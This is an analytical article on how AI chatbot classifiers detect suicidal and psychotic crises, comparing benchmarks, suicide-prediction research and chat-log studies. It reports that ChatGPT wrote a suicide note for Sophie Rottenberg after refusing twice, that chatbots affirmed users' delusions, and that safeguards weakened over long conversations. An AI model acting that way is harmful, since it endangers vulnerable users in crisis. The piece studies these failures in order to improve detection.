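The sensitivity of Verily's own filter fell only slightly, from 99.0% on Verily's dataset to 98.2% on NVIDIA's, so a sensitivity figure can sometimes carry over. The filter is a language model with clinical instructions, so the result offers some support for detectors that work from written definitions. But Verily developed the filter with its own dataset, and NVIDIA's tests only suicide and self-harm, so this study doesn't show how well the filter's figures for psychosis would hold up elsewhere.

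Verily also has a commercial interest in the comparison. It paid for the study, and eight of the nine authors work for the company and own shares in it. The ninth, John Torous, is the psychiatrist who co-wrote the typology that the Vanderbilt team used. Both clinicians who labelled the first dataset are Verily employees, and one checked the labels of the second with Torous. Verily chose categories that its own product covers and a general filter doesn't, which favours the product. This interest is a reason to doubt the ranking of the filters, but it does less to explain why OpenAI's model did so much better on one set than on the other.

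Because sensitivity differs between categories, a classifier could miss a larger share of crises among ordinary users even if it detects each kind of crisis equally well in everyone. Suppose four in five crises among users with a history are suicidal and the rest psychotic, while among ordinary users the split is even. At the sensitivities measured for OpenAI's moderation model, 69% for suicidal crises and 21% for psychotic ones, overall sensitivity would be 59% in the first group and 45% in the second. These proportions of suicidal and psychotic crises are invented, and chatbot companies have not published the real ones. OpenAI may have changed the model since 2025, and the study doesn't establish that ChatGPT relies on it to detect distress.

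### Plain and indirect signals

*InvisibleBench*, published in November 2025, examines how openly people speak. Its scripted users are family caregivers, who come to a chatbot because someone else is ill, so they represent ordinary users better than members of a suicide forum do. In one example, a woman caring for her mother with dementia asks ordinary questions for months, then writes, "I don't know how much longer I can keep doing this".

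The four models' scores varied widely, but all of them did worse on masked signals than on explicit ones.

| Model | Explicit signals detected | Masked signals detected | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.3% | 31.2% | 27.1 |
| DeepSeek Chat v3 | 42.5% | 12.0% | 30.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 6.5% | 22.2 |
| GPT-4o mini | 18.2% | 5.3% | 12.9 |

The benchmark's overall safety score is the plain average of the two columns, which assumes that half of all signals are masked. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that gives about 45%. With its scores in both columns unchanged, the same model would score 56% on Verily's mix, in which 91.1% of messages were explicit, and 34% if 91.1% were masked instead.

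The levels themselves deserve little trust. When the benchmark came out, a planned comparison of its AI judge (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) with human experts had not taken place. Each model went through the 17 scenarios only once. The benchmark's only author, Ali Madad, works at GiveCare, which publishes it.

The scores may also reflect how the models replied more than what they detected. The judge compared each reply with an ideal one that included the American crisis line, so a model that detected the danger but didn't give that number could have lost credit. Another experiment makes this explanation more likely. When Song and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini directly whether posts were suicidal, it flagged about 98% of the implicit ones. In *InvisibleBench*, it detected 5.3% of masked signals in conversation. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the posts were long and the scenarios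 different. But a gap that wide suggests that a model can read a hint correctly when that is its only task, as it is for a separate classifier, and still fail to act on it in a chat.

The claim that models do worse with indirect signals is more credible because other evidence supports it. GPT-5 with a cautious prompt also did much worse on Song and colleagues' implicit posts, and in August 2026 Transluce still found some weakness when the signs were less clear. OpenAI has since reported gains for GPT-6 Astra, but in safe replies rather than sensitivity. So the weakness probably persists in current systems, but its size in late 2026 is uncertain.

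### Do people with no history speak less plainly?

This weakness would put ordinary users at a disadvantage only if they express distress less plainly than people with a history do, and the argument lacks evidence that they do. The Verily study and *InvisibleBench* can't provide it, because every Verily message and every caregiver in *InvisibleBench* is simulated. Song and colleagues' implicit posts can't either, because a language model wrote them.

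Such a difference is plausible because someone who has been through treatment has heard doctors name the symptoms and has practised describing them. A person in a first episode may report only that everything suddenly makes sense.

But experience can also teach people to hide their symptoms. The Danish student knew what to say to get out of hospital while he was still psychotic, and a patient who fears another admission might be just as careful with a chatbot. Coded language may also be more common among people with long experience. Verily's researchers drew partly on online communities, including a self-harm forum, for expressions that a newcomer wouldn't know. People with no psychiatric history can also be explicit and write "I want to die".

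Researchers could test this by collecting real chats from people who later had a crisis, checking their medical records, and asking clinicians who haven't seen the records to rate how plainly each person had expressed distress. The sample would have to include people whose crisis came to light outside the chat, because otherwise it would again favour those who speak openly.

Even a real difference in wording might have a modest effect. If history matters only because it changes how plainly people speak, the gap in sensitivity between the two groups is

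gap = (difference in the share who speak plainly) × (difference in sensitivity between plain and indirect signals)

Suppose 80% of users with a history speak plainly and 50% of ordinary users do. If the classifier were 23 points more sensitive to plain messages, the average difference in *InvisibleBench*, it would be about seven points less sensitive for ordinary users. If the difference were 34 points, as between GPT-5's results on explicit and implicit posts, it would be about ten points less sensitive for them. Neither difference could produce the 40-point gap in the invented example, even if everyone with a history spoke plainly and nobody else did. The 48-point difference between suicidal and psychotic messages in the Verily study could produce that gap only if the two groups had almost entirely different kinds of crisis.

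## What suicide-prediction research shows about missed cases

Researchers who predict suicide can count the cases they miss more easily than a chatbot company can, because a death enters public records whether or not the person ever spoke about suicide. They rate people's risk, then check who died after a low rating. In more than forty years of this work, about half or more of the suicides have been among people the model or clinician did not flag.

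These results don't transfer directly to chatbots. Most of the models use medical records to forecast an event months or years away, whereas a distress classifier assesses what someone is typing now. But suicide researchers have also studied missed cases, some of which involved people with no known history.

### How many suicides the models miss

*Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which the psychiatrist Alex Pokorny used rating scales to assess 4,800 men on their first admission to a veterans' hospital in Houston. He rated 803 of them high-risk. Over the next five years, 30 of the 803 died by suicide, so 96.3% of the high-risk predictions were false. Another 37 men died by suicide among the 3,997 he had rated lower. The high-risk men were four times as likely to die by suicide, but most of the suicides were in the lower-rated group.

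Pokorny thought misses were inevitable, because patients sometimes hide their plans and because their circumstances change. False alarms troubled him more. He wrote that a test identifying only half of future suicides would be very helpful if it raised no false alarms.

Later reviews pooled many such studies. *Meta-analysis of the strength of exploratory suicide prediction models* (Corke, Mullin and colleagues, 2021) combined 102 models covering 20 million people and nearly 107,000 suicides. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 53 machine learning studies with 35 million records. Its suicide figures below come from 12 sets of results in which researchers followed a whole group of people instead of selecting cases. Pokorny's sensitivity and specificity are calculated from his counts.

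| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Flagged people who died by suicide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pokorny's study | 45% | 84% | 3.7% |
| Corke and colleagues | 44% | 84% | 2.8% |
| Spittal and colleagues | 45% | 95% | 6% |

The machine-learning models caught about the same share of suicides as Pokorny's scales, with roughly a third as many false alarms. Spittal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the models are no better than traditional risk scales. The rows cover different people, follow-up periods and thresholds, so their figures are not directly comparable. When Corke and colleagues compared types of model, the advantage of machine learning was not statistically significant. Most of the models they pooled were also tested on the same deaths used to fit them, which made those deaths easier to predict.

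The share of suicides missed also depends on the threshold. When a study reported several thresholds, Spittal and colleagues used the one that flags the riskiest 5% of people. A model that flags 5% of people and catches 45% of the suicides catches nine times as many as picking the same number of people at random would. A looser threshold could catch more. One Swedish model in the review identified 84% of the young psychiatric outpatients who went on to harm themselves or die by suicide, but it also flagged about half of the other patients (its specificity was 48%).

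How researchers choose their subjects can change the apparent sensitivity even more. For self-harm that led to hospital treatment, the pooled sensitivity was 46% in studies that followed a whole group but 82% in case-control studies, which select people who have harmed themselves and compare them with people who have not. A Turkish study in the review, for example, compared emergency patients who had attempted suicide with healthy people. This is another example of the spectrum effect, but the two kinds of study also used different data and populations, so study design may not account for the whole 36-point gap.

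The quality of the research is another reason for caution. Spittal and colleagues judged only three of the 53 studies to have a low risk of bias.

### Models that look for a history

Corke and colleagues also counted how many of the 102 models included each risk factor. An earlier suicide attempt or other self-harm was the most common, appearing in 68. Depression appeared in 50, alcohol or drug use in 34, suicidal thoughts in 31 and an earlier psychiatric admission in 24.

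Someone with none of these on record will usually get a low score. Their risk may really be low, or they may never have told a doctor about their drinking or suicidal thoughts. A model that uses suicidal thoughts as a risk factor depends on patients admitting to them, so it gives the same score to a patient who has none and one who lies about them.

Suicide-prediction models miss many people who have a long clinical record. All 37 of the men Pokorny missed had been admitted to a psychiatric service. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, 22 of the 53 studies covered only psychiatric patients and six covered people who had harmed themselves. The reviews don't report separate sensitivities for people with and without a known history, so the pooled figures don't establish whether the missed suicides are mainly people without one.

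Corke and colleagues found that models worked better in the general population and in primary care than among people who had already attempted suicide or harmed themselves. Their explanation is that an earlier attempt is the most useful risk factor, and it can't distinguish between people who have all made one. A model may therefore do well in the general population by separating people with an earlier attempt from people without one, yet fail to identify which people without one will die by suicide.

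### Suicides without earlier signs

*Developing a risk prediction model for death at first suicide attempt* (Arunpongpaisal, Assanangkornchai and Chongsuvivatwong, 2024) cites an analysis of American death records from 2005 to 2013 in which 79% of the people who died by suicide died on their first attempt. If that is right, a rule that flagged only people with an earlier attempt would catch at most 21% of suicides.

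The people who died on a first attempt were more likely to be male, married and over 64 than those with earlier attempts. They were less likely to have a documented mental health condition, and less likely to have told others what they intended. A system that relies on disclosures or diagnoses is badly suited to finding them.

The proportion of suicides with no earlier sign of suicidality depends on how thoroughly researchers look for one. *Genetic Liabilities to Neuropsychiatric Conditions in Suicide Deaths With No Prior Suicidality* (Coon, Shabalin and colleagues, 2025) examined 2,769 suicides in Utah. The researchers searched diagnostic codes and used software to search clinicians' notes for mentions of suicidal thoughts or behaviour. They found no earlier sign in 1,337 cases, or 48%. Searching the notes raised the number of people with earlier signs by about a third. The share with no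 earlier sign would have been about 61% if they had used only the codes.

Even 48% is probably too high, since some people will have had suicidal thoughts that no doctor wrote down. That figure also includes people with a known history in the sense used here, such as someone who had taken antidepressants for years without mentioning suicide. Citing earlier work, including a federal report on 27 American states, Coon and colleagues state that about half of people who die by suicide show no evidence of a psychiatric diagnosis. These could be largely the same people as those without earlier suicidality, but not necessarily.

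Arunpongpaisal and colleagues analysed 3,324 first suicide attempts from 2017 and 2018 in Thailand's national register, of which 1,680 (50.5%) were fatal. The register includes survivors only if they reached public health services, so it leaves out many less serious attempts, and 50.5% can't be taken as the fatality rate for all first attempts.

Based on the published percentages, about 7% of the people who died had a recorded depressive disorder, 13% had a psychotic disorder and 35% had shown warning signs of suicide, which leaves about two-thirds with no recorded warning signs. Only about 13% of survivors had shown them. For people who died at home, health workers reconstructed the history afterwards, so some information is likely missing. The 7% rate of depression suggests that doctors missed many cases or that many were not recorded in the register.

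Arunpongpaisal and colleagues used these data to build a model with 85% sensitivity and 83% specificity, far better than the pooled results for other models. But it only estimates who will die among people who attempt suicide, half of whom died in these data, and one of its inputs is whether the person intended to die. It can't identify people who will later make a first attempt.

### Undiagnosed illness or a different path to suicide?

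Coon and colleagues found significantly fewer psychiatric diagnoses among people who died by suicide without earlier suicidality than among those with it. One possible explanation is that the first group were just as ill but had never seen a psychiatrist, in which case better access to care would reveal them. In a later study, the researchers tried to test this explanation with genetics. If less care were the only reason for the fewer diagnoses, the two groups should have had the same inherited liability to mental illness.

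To measure this, the team calculated polygenic scores, which estimate how strongly a person's genes incline them towards a trait:

score = sum over genetic variants of (copies of the variant × its estimated effect on the trait)

They scaled the scores so that the average in a comparison group of about 19,500 people was 0, with a standard deviation of 1.

| Trait or condition | No earlier suicidality (1,337) | Earlier suicidality (1,432) |
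|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Depressed mood | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Anxiety | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| Major depression | 0.15 | 0.24 |
| Schizophrenia | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| ADHD | 0.10 | 0.07 |

People without earlier suicidality scored significantly lower on the first four rows of the table, but their scores for neuroticism and depressed mood were indistinguishable from the comparison group's. Coon and colleagues conclude that fewer diagnoses in this group reflect lower liability and not merely a lack of care.

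The result suggests that lack of care isn't the whole explanation, but it is much less clear how much lack of care does explain, because the differences are tiny. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one with earlier suicidality would have the higher neuroticism score about 53% of the time. The polygenic scores explained less than 1% of the variation, though the true difference could be larger because such scores capture only part of what people inherit.

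The results for schizophrenia fit the conclusion less well. In the earlier study, doctors had diagnosed it in 12.8% of people with earlier suicidality, while the rate among those without was only modestly higher than in a control group. Yet both groups had similar inherited liability, well above average. Coon and colleagues acknowledge that some of the people without earlier suicidality may have had undiagnosed schizophrenia, though the liability score may also pick up milder traits.

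The sample leaves out the people about whom least is known. The study needed health records, clinical notes and DNA, which were available for about 18% of the suicides in the period. Someone who never saw a doctor could not be in it. The people without earlier suicidality were also older, at 47.5 years on average against 41.4, and 83% of them were men. (The paper's discussion calls them younger, but its own figures show the reverse.)

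The two explanations have different consequences for a distress classifier. A man with undiagnosed depression may describe poor sleep and hopelessness to a chatbot, and a classifier trained on patients could recognise these signs. A man who was never depressed in the usual sense and becomes suicidal within days of a bankruptcy or an arrest may not use such language. The genetic data can't show how either man would write.

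### The case for prediction

Seyedsalehi and Fazel object to judging prediction models by how many suicides fall in the "low-risk" group. A model that estimates probabilities does not need such a group. If the cut-off is 2%, patients at 1.9% and 2.1% get different labels although their risks are almost the same, while patients at 2.1% and 15% get the same label. With the probability, a doctor can choose a cut-off that suits the treatment and the patient. For example, she might set a higher cut-off for hospital admission if the patient has a lot of support at home.

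Probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 2% of the people given a 2% risk of suicide go on to die by suicide. Seyedsalehi and Fazel point to OxSATS, a model that uses 11 pieces of information to estimate the risk of suicide in the year after self-harm. Researchers developed it with data on over 37,000 people in Sweden, and it was well calibrated when they tested it on other people. A distress classifier could be checked the same way. If it is calibrated, clinicians who read 1,000 conversations it scored at 0.3 should find a crisis in about 300.

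This is a good argument for better models, but calibration doesn't reduce the number of people missed. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 2% risk and another 99,000 a risk of 0.03%. About 20 people die in the smaller group and 30 in the larger one, so 60% of the deaths occur among people with a very low estimate, as in Rose's argument about low-risk populations. The model has no information to distinguish those 30 people from the rest of the larger group.

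A model can be worth using even if it misses most cases. Spittal and colleagues cite a simulation in which follow-up contact with flagged patients was cost-effective as long as the test had at least 95% specificity and 17% sensitivity, which means it could miss 83% of the people it was meant to identify. That may be acceptable if the people missed still get ordinary care, but less so if a low score reassures staff, a danger that Spittal and colleagues also raise.

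The evidence for the models is mixed. Seyedsalehi, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *Prediction models for self-harm and suicide*, reviewed 167 models and identified five that performed well on new data. In these tests, models had a median 81% chance of ranking a person who later harmed themselves or died by suicide above one who did not, similar to models in other areas of medicine. They argue that pessimism about predicting suicide is "not evidence-based".

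The review's own findings suggest that some pessimism is reasonable. Researchers had tested only 14 of the 167 models on new data, and all the studies that developed models had a high risk of bias. Some of the five successful models overestimated the risk of suicide by a factor of two to four among the people they ranked highest. Fazel, the review's senior author, also led the development of OxMIS, one of the five. OxMIS was the only model with outside tests at low risk of bias, but one of its two tests came from the paper in which his team introduced it.

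All five successful models were built for people who have a severe mental illness or have just seen a doctor. So the field's best results come from the kind of population that critics say distress classifiers depend on too heavily.

Critics of risk labels propose offering everyone the same precautions instead. Nielssen and colleagues argue that if a treatment is effective and harmless enough to give to the many people a model wrongly flags, it is hard to justify withholding it from patients with low scores. Their argument is about psychiatric patients, all of whom have a raised risk, so it is weaker for chatbot users in general.

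### False alarms that later come true

*Are false positives in suicide classification models a risk group?* (Haghish, Laeng and Czajkowski, 2023) provides the best evidence here that a model trained to recognise people with a history of suicide attempts can also find at-risk people without one. The study used a questionnaire that over 11,000 Norwegian pupils aged 12 to 20 answered in 1992. About 8% said they had tried to take their own life. The researchers trained a model to recognise these pupils from their answers about mood, school, family, friends and many other topics, then tested it on pupils who were not in the training data.

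The false positives were pupils who reported no suicide attempt but resembled those who did. When the survey was repeated two years later, they were 2.96 times as likely as unflagged pupils to report a first attempt when the model's specificity was 60%, and 7.22 times as likely when it was 97.5%. Many of these flags were therefore early rather than simply wrong. Still, only about 2% of the pupils who answered in 1994 reported a first attempt, so even at the highest ratio most false positives probably did not report one.

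Haghish and colleagues don't report how many of the first attempts the model caught, but the ratios imply an answer. If the model flags a share *f* of the pupils with no earlier attempt, and these are *r* times as likely to make one as the rest, then

share of first attempts caught = (f × r) / (f × r + 1 − f)

At 60% specificity, the model flags 40% of the pupils without an earlier attempt and catches about 66% of those who later make a first attempt. At 97.5% specificity, it flags 2.5% of the pupils without an earlier attempt and catches about 16% of those who later make one. This assumes that flagged and unflagged pupils were equally likely to answer the second survey.

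The model was better at recognising pupils who had already made an attempt, identifying 85% of them at a specificity of 76%. It identified only about 66% of future first attempts at a lower specificity, so it would have identified no more than that at 76%. Its sensitivity was therefore at least 19 points higher for pupils with a history of attempts, as the claim about distress classifiers predicts.

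The gap may also exist because the model had to identify one group from something in their past and the other from something that had not happened yet. Some of the pupils who made a first attempt by 1994 may have been well in 1992, with nothing in their answers for any model to find. The number of first attempts in the test group was also small, and both surveys relied on what teenagers chose to report. The model still caught far more of the first attempts than chance would at every setting, so what it had learned from pupils with a history was of some use for the others.

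### How far the comparison with chatbots holds

Time is the most important difference between these models and a distress classifier. In the review by Spittal and colleagues, only three studies predicted events within 30 days, while 26 made predictions over a year or more. If a man loses his business in June and becomes suicidal, a risk score from January could not have taken the loss into account. Corke and colleagues raise the possibility that most of the uncertainty about suicide is of this kind, which no amount of earlier information would remove. A distress classifier has an easier task in this respect because it tries to detect a state that already exists, and it can check again with every message.

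A distress classifier also has better evidence. Most of the suicide models use diagnoses, prescriptions and insurance claims, which exist only because someone went to a doctor, while a chatbot user can reveal a crisis at any time without an appointment. For both reasons, the pooled sensitivity of 45% is a poor estimate of the share of people in crisis that a distress classifier catches. That share could be much higher among people who speak openly.

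If half of the people who later die by suicide never reveal suicidal thoughts to a chatbot, even a perfect classifier will miss half of the deaths.

People may hide suicidal plans from both clinicians and chatbots, but perhaps less often from chatbots. Pokorny's patients had reasons to hide their plans from a psychiatrist who could keep them in hospital. People may feel freer to disclose such plans to software that seems private and doesn't judge them. If so, chatbot conversations could reveal suicide risk in the people whom clinics miss.

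### What Sophie Rottenberg told ChatGPT

This happened with Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American who died by suicide in February 2025. MPR News' *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026), an NPR report, describes how she had left her job as a health policy analyst, travelled, and climbed Kilimanjaro. That autumn she began to complain of anxiety and poor sleep, and moved in with her parents, who assumed she was worried about finding work. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist.

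According to her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, neither her parents nor her best friend knew how bad things were, and her therapist did not know she was suicidal. But she had used a prompt from Reddit to make ChatGPT act as a therapist called Harry, and had told it she was having suicidal thoughts. Months after her death, her friend found nearly 1,800 pages of these conversations on her laptop.

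A model based on medical records would probably have given her a low score. She was a young woman, and being male and being older were among the more common risk factors in the models that Corke and colleagues reviewed. She had recently seen doctors about physical complaints and had a new therapist, and the report mentions no earlier attempt. But the chatbot had a direct statement, which even a crude classifier should catch.

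The failure therefore came after detection was already possible. ChatGPT praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional and calling a crisis line. It twice refused to write her suicide note, then wrote it when she asked a third time. Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist who read the log, told NPR that the chatbot had responded to her requests and not necessarily to her state of mind. It never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist, a question Whiteside considered essential. The log can't show whether a separate classifier also scored these messages, or what threshold it used.

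The account describes no illness before that autumn, but by the winter Rottenberg was in therapy and asking ChatGPT about psychiatric drugs, so she is not a clear example of a user with no known history. Her case is evidence only that a person can tell a chatbot what she hides from a clinician, and one case can't show how often this happens. It also came to light only because she had confided in the chatbot and someone found the log, and people who tell neither a therapist nor a chatbot leave no such log.

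Reiley believes that without ChatGPT her daughter would have confided more in the people around her and might still be alive. If she is right, chatbots may draw disclosures away from people who could have acted on them, as well as reveal thoughts that would otherwise stay hidden. Clinics would then miss more cases than before. Nobody can know what Rottenberg would have done, and the clinical studies show that many people hid suicidal thoughts long before chatbots existed.

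OpenAI later responded to this problem by letting users name a trusted contact, but this depends on the user's cooperation. Someone who doesn't want to be found out can use another account with no contact set up. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins University, told MPR News that the option was a small step in the right direction. She would prefer a trained person to join the conversation.

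It is uncertain whether people who die on a first attempt would tell a chatbot more than they tell other people. The American records on them end in 2013, years before ChatGPT, and the people in those records were more often men over 64 than women in their twenties. Even in Rottenberg's log, statements about suicide were a small part of what she wrote. She mostly used ChatGPT as an assistant, to look up recipes, improve her cover letters and suggest names for a puppy.

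## Why gradual deterioration escapes message-by-message detection

A classifier that read Rottenberg's messages one at a time would not have flagged most of them. Her way of using ChatGPT is common. According to *Remembering Is Not Enough* (2026), many people who turn to a chatbot for mental health support begin with everyday tasks and disclose sensitive concerns only later. If such a person gets worse gradually, every message may score below a fixed threshold.

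A hypothetical man uses a chatbot for work. In March he asks for help with a budget, and the classifier scores the message at 0.04. In April he mentions that he gets more done at night (0.06). In May he complains that nobody at the office understands his idea (0.09), and in June he writes that he has stopped answering his sister's calls because she slows him down (0.14). With a threshold of 0.5, the service flags none of these messages. Flagging any one of them alone would be wrong, because plenty of healthy people write such things. But a friend who read all four in a row might well worry.

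Weak signals can add up to strong evidence. Suppose each of ten messages is twice as likely to come from someone in crisis as from someone who is well. With a base rate of 0.15%, one such message raises the estimated chance of a crisis to only 0.3%. Ten independent ones multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, which raises the chance to about 61%. Real messages aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower. Ten remarks about insomnia in one night, for example, are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. But a system that discards each score before processing the next message can't combine any of this evidence.

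### The Stanford chat logs

In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) examined what people type to chatbots as they develop false beliefs. They used the logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from a chatbot. The logs contain 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. Eleven of the logs have dates, and each of those covers 346 to 1,006 days.

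Some participants answered an online survey that the team publicised between September 2025 and January 2026 through announcements, a private social media site and word of mouth. Others came through the Human Line Project, and journalists referred a few. The researchers left out logs that showed no sign of delusions, so their figures apply only to people in a delusional spiral (a long exchange in which a user's false beliefs grow while the chatbot affirms or extends them). They had no medical records, and only four participants gave their age and sex, so the study can't show how many of the 19 had no known history. At least one had told the chatbot about earlier diagnoses.

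Several of the spirals began with ordinary use. One user asked for career advice and later planned a wedding with a character the chatbot was playing. Another discussed physics, came to believe they had invented a way to see into the future, and decided to notify space agencies.

The team couldn't read every message closely, so it had a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, score each one against 28 codes, such as whether a user endorses a delusion. The team also gave the model the three preceding messages as context. The model found delusional thinking in 15.5% of user messages.

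To check the labels, the researchers rated 560 examples themselves. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Kappa was 0.566 between the model and the majority of three human raters, and 0.613 among the humans, so the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. But the model applied the codes too often. In the randomly drawn half of the sample, it marked 49 of 280 messages as matches, while the human majority marked 25. If the model overapplied the delusion codes as much as it did the average code, the true share of delusional messages could be well below 15.5%.

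The figure for suicidal thoughts is more likely to be too low. Two researchers read all 81 user messages that the model marked as suicidal and confirmed 69. They did not read the hundreds of thousands of unmarked messages, and they set a strict cut-off for codes about harm, so 69 is a minimum.

A detector limited to explicit suicidal language could have flagged only those 69 messages, plus any that the model missed. If users wrote about half of all the messages, the model labelled some 30,000 user messages as delusional, more than 400 for each confirmed suicidal one. The detector would not have flagged one user's claim to have invented faster-than-light travel or another's talk of telepathy with the chatbot.

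One message is enough for such a detector to flag a person, though. Moore and colleagues write that many participants discussed self-harm, suicide or violence, so it might have flagged several of them at some point, perhaps long after the delusions began. In the researchers' summaries, self-harm is a main theme of only one log, whose writer died by suicide while messaging the chatbot.

These logs are better evidence that detectors look for the wrong thing than that deterioration happens in steps too small to notice. Even if the true rate of delusional messages is half the reported rate, a detector reading one message at a time would have had thousands of chances to catch a delusion. Moore and colleagues did not measure when each user's beliefs changed, so it's unclear how long the subtle signs lasted before the obvious ones began. They also warn that their codes can't separate a delusional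 log from a normal one, because some of the same content appears in fiction and other harmless chats.

### Finding the turn where risk begins

People also find it hard to say when a conversation becomes dangerous. In *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, the study with language models playing patients, five licensed psychologists marked each turn of 662 conversations as safe or risky. They judged 499 conversations risky. In 426 of these, at least two psychologists saw a risk, so the researchers could compare when each thought it began. The psychologists chose the same turn in 261 conversations (61.3%), were one turn apart in 57 (13.4%) and were further apart in 108 (25.4%).

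The study, from the health company Sword Health, used these labels to test a two-stage detector on 400 of the conversations. A small classifier reads each message along with the earlier turns, and a slower model then checks anything it flags.

| | Whole conversation | Single turn |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity (95% confidence interval) | 92% (89–95%) | 57% (53–61%) |
| Specificity (95% confidence interval) | 85% (78–91%) | 96% (95–97%) |
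| Agreement among psychologists (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.79 | 0.60 |

Sensitivity is higher for whole conversations because the detector has several chances to flag a risky turn. If a conversation had three risky turns and the detector had an independent 57% chance of catching each, it would catch at least one of them 92% of the time. False alarms add up in the same way, which is why specificity is lower.

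Of the 264 risky conversations in the test, the detector first raised a flag at the turn the psychologists had chosen in 146. It was early in five, one turn late in 37 and two or more turns late in 55. It never flagged the other 21. The detector therefore flagged 92% of the conversations at some point, and 57% at or before the chosen turn. The 57% partly reflects the lack of a single correct answer about where risk starts. In a half-hour chat, a delay of two turns may not matter much, and the 92% is the more useful figure.

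The study provides less evidence about people who deteriorate over weeks. Only 47 of the 400 conversations had 19 turns or more, while the longest conversation in the Stanford logs had 5,067 messages. The detector also started afresh with each conversation, and the study covered only self-harm and harm to others. The researchers counted a turn as risky if even one psychologist judged it risky. When they required a majority instead, the detector's precision for harm to others fell from 84% to 55%, though its results for self-harm barely changed.

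### Safeguards in long conversations

As a user's condition worsens, the chatbot's replies may get worse too. In its August 2025 post, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT might direct a user to a suicide hotline when they first mention suicidal intent, but after many messages give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT did well in short exchanges but struggled in long ones, especially when teenagers built elaborate scenarios.

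*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) found that chatbots' concerning behaviour in simulated chats increased with the number of turns, and that it rose faster when the simulated user had mania or psychosis than when the user had depression or obsessive-compulsive disorder. But some conversations hardly escalated, some escalated right after the first turn and stayed bad, and some got worse and then recovered.

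This weakening affects the model that writes the replies, which is one of a service's two detectors. A separate classifier that scores each message on its own has an advantage here because it doesn't have to keep track of a long conversation. A classifier that reads the whole conversation can detect a slow decline but may weaken in the same way as the chat model. The Sword Health detector did about as well on conversations of 11 to 18 turns as on shorter ones, but these are far too short to show whether it would weaken in long conversations.

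In May 2026, OpenAI reported that safe responses in its difficult long-conversation tests had improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Without the starting figures, it is hard to know how good the results now are, because a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%.

### Comparing users with their own past

Instead of comparing every message with the same threshold, a service could compare each user with their own past. Factories have long used a method called the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, to notice when a machine drifts slowly out of adjustment. Applied to chats, it would start with a user's usual weekly score and the spread (standard deviation) of that score from week to week. Each new score becomes a distance from normal:

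distance = (score − usual score) / spread

The service then keeps a running sum, which can't fall below zero:

new sum = the larger of 0 and (old sum + distance − allowance)

The allowance makes the rule ignore small fluctuations, and the service raises an alarm when the sum passes a set limit. For example, a user might have a usual score of 0.05 and a spread of 0.02, with the allowance set at 0.5 and the limit at 5.

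| Week | Score | Distance from normal | Cumulative sum | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.10 | 2.5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 0.14 | 4.5 | 6 | Yes |

A fixed threshold of 0.5 would stay silent throughout, since the highest score is only 0.14.

This approach could work particularly well for people with no known history, because it doesn't require them to sound like patients. The word-counting classifier described earlier gives about 0.05 to a message with none of its clinical words and 0.12 to the manic message about prime numbers, which is still far below any sensible fixed threshold. But if this user's weekly score rose from 0.05 to 0.12 and stayed there, the sum would reach 3 in the first week and 6 in the second. A person who has chatted about work for a year before a first episode also provides the healthy baseline that the method needs.

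However, the rule detects change, and most changes aren't signs of illness. In that classifier, the only word that raised the manic message's score was "slept", so a new father who starts asking about his baby's sleep could set off the same alarm. Someone who begins a horror novel or goes through a divorce could also set it off.

Chance alone produces many false alarms in a large population. If a healthy user's scores vary independently in a bell curve around 0.05, the average wait for a false alarm is about 940 weeks, or 18 years, by a standard approximation. Among 100 million such users, there would still be about 107,000 false alarms a week. The false alarm rate is also sensitive to the estimated spread of the scores. If the service estimates the spread at 0.02 after a few calm weeks but it is really 0.03, the average wait drops to about 72 weeks and false alarms rise to about 1.4 million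 a week.

New users have no baseline. The service would need weeks of chats to estimate one, and if someone signs up in the middle of a crisis, it would learn to treat the crisis as normal. A weekly sum is also too slow for someone like Ms. A, who went from her first questions about her dead brother to a psychiatric hospital within hours. A very slow decline is also hard to detect, because the service has to update baselines as people's interests and habits change, and a baseline that follows the user closely will also adjust to the symptoms of an illness.

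The rule also raises a privacy problem. The company would need to keep a usual score, a spread and a running sum for each person, though not the chats themselves. These numbers amount to a mental health record of every user, including the great majority who never have a crisis, and many people wouldn't want a chatbot company to hold one.

### What current products do across conversations

ChatGPT's safety summaries, which are short notes on earlier signs of danger, are a more limited form of memory. In more than 4,000 internal evaluations, they scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy. OpenAI's account does not mention any comparison with a user's normal behaviour. It says that a conversation may contain "subtle signs" of harmful intent, but not how strong a sign must be to be included in a summary. The summaries may therefore be little help in detecting a gradual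 rise in message scores, such as from 0.06 to 0.10 to 0.14.

The alerts that ChatGPT sends to parents are the best outside evidence of how a deployed system treats a user's history, though the evidence is thin. In tests described in the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), testers used new accounts to play four teenagers in crisis for between five minutes and an hour. They made explicit disclosures from the first few exchanges, but no alerts were sent. In separate tests that ran for weeks, they received four alerts. Two came from an account with 990 prompts, arriving three hours and three days after the first crisis-level disclosure. The other two came from an account with 450 prompts, within an hour of testing on the topics concerned.

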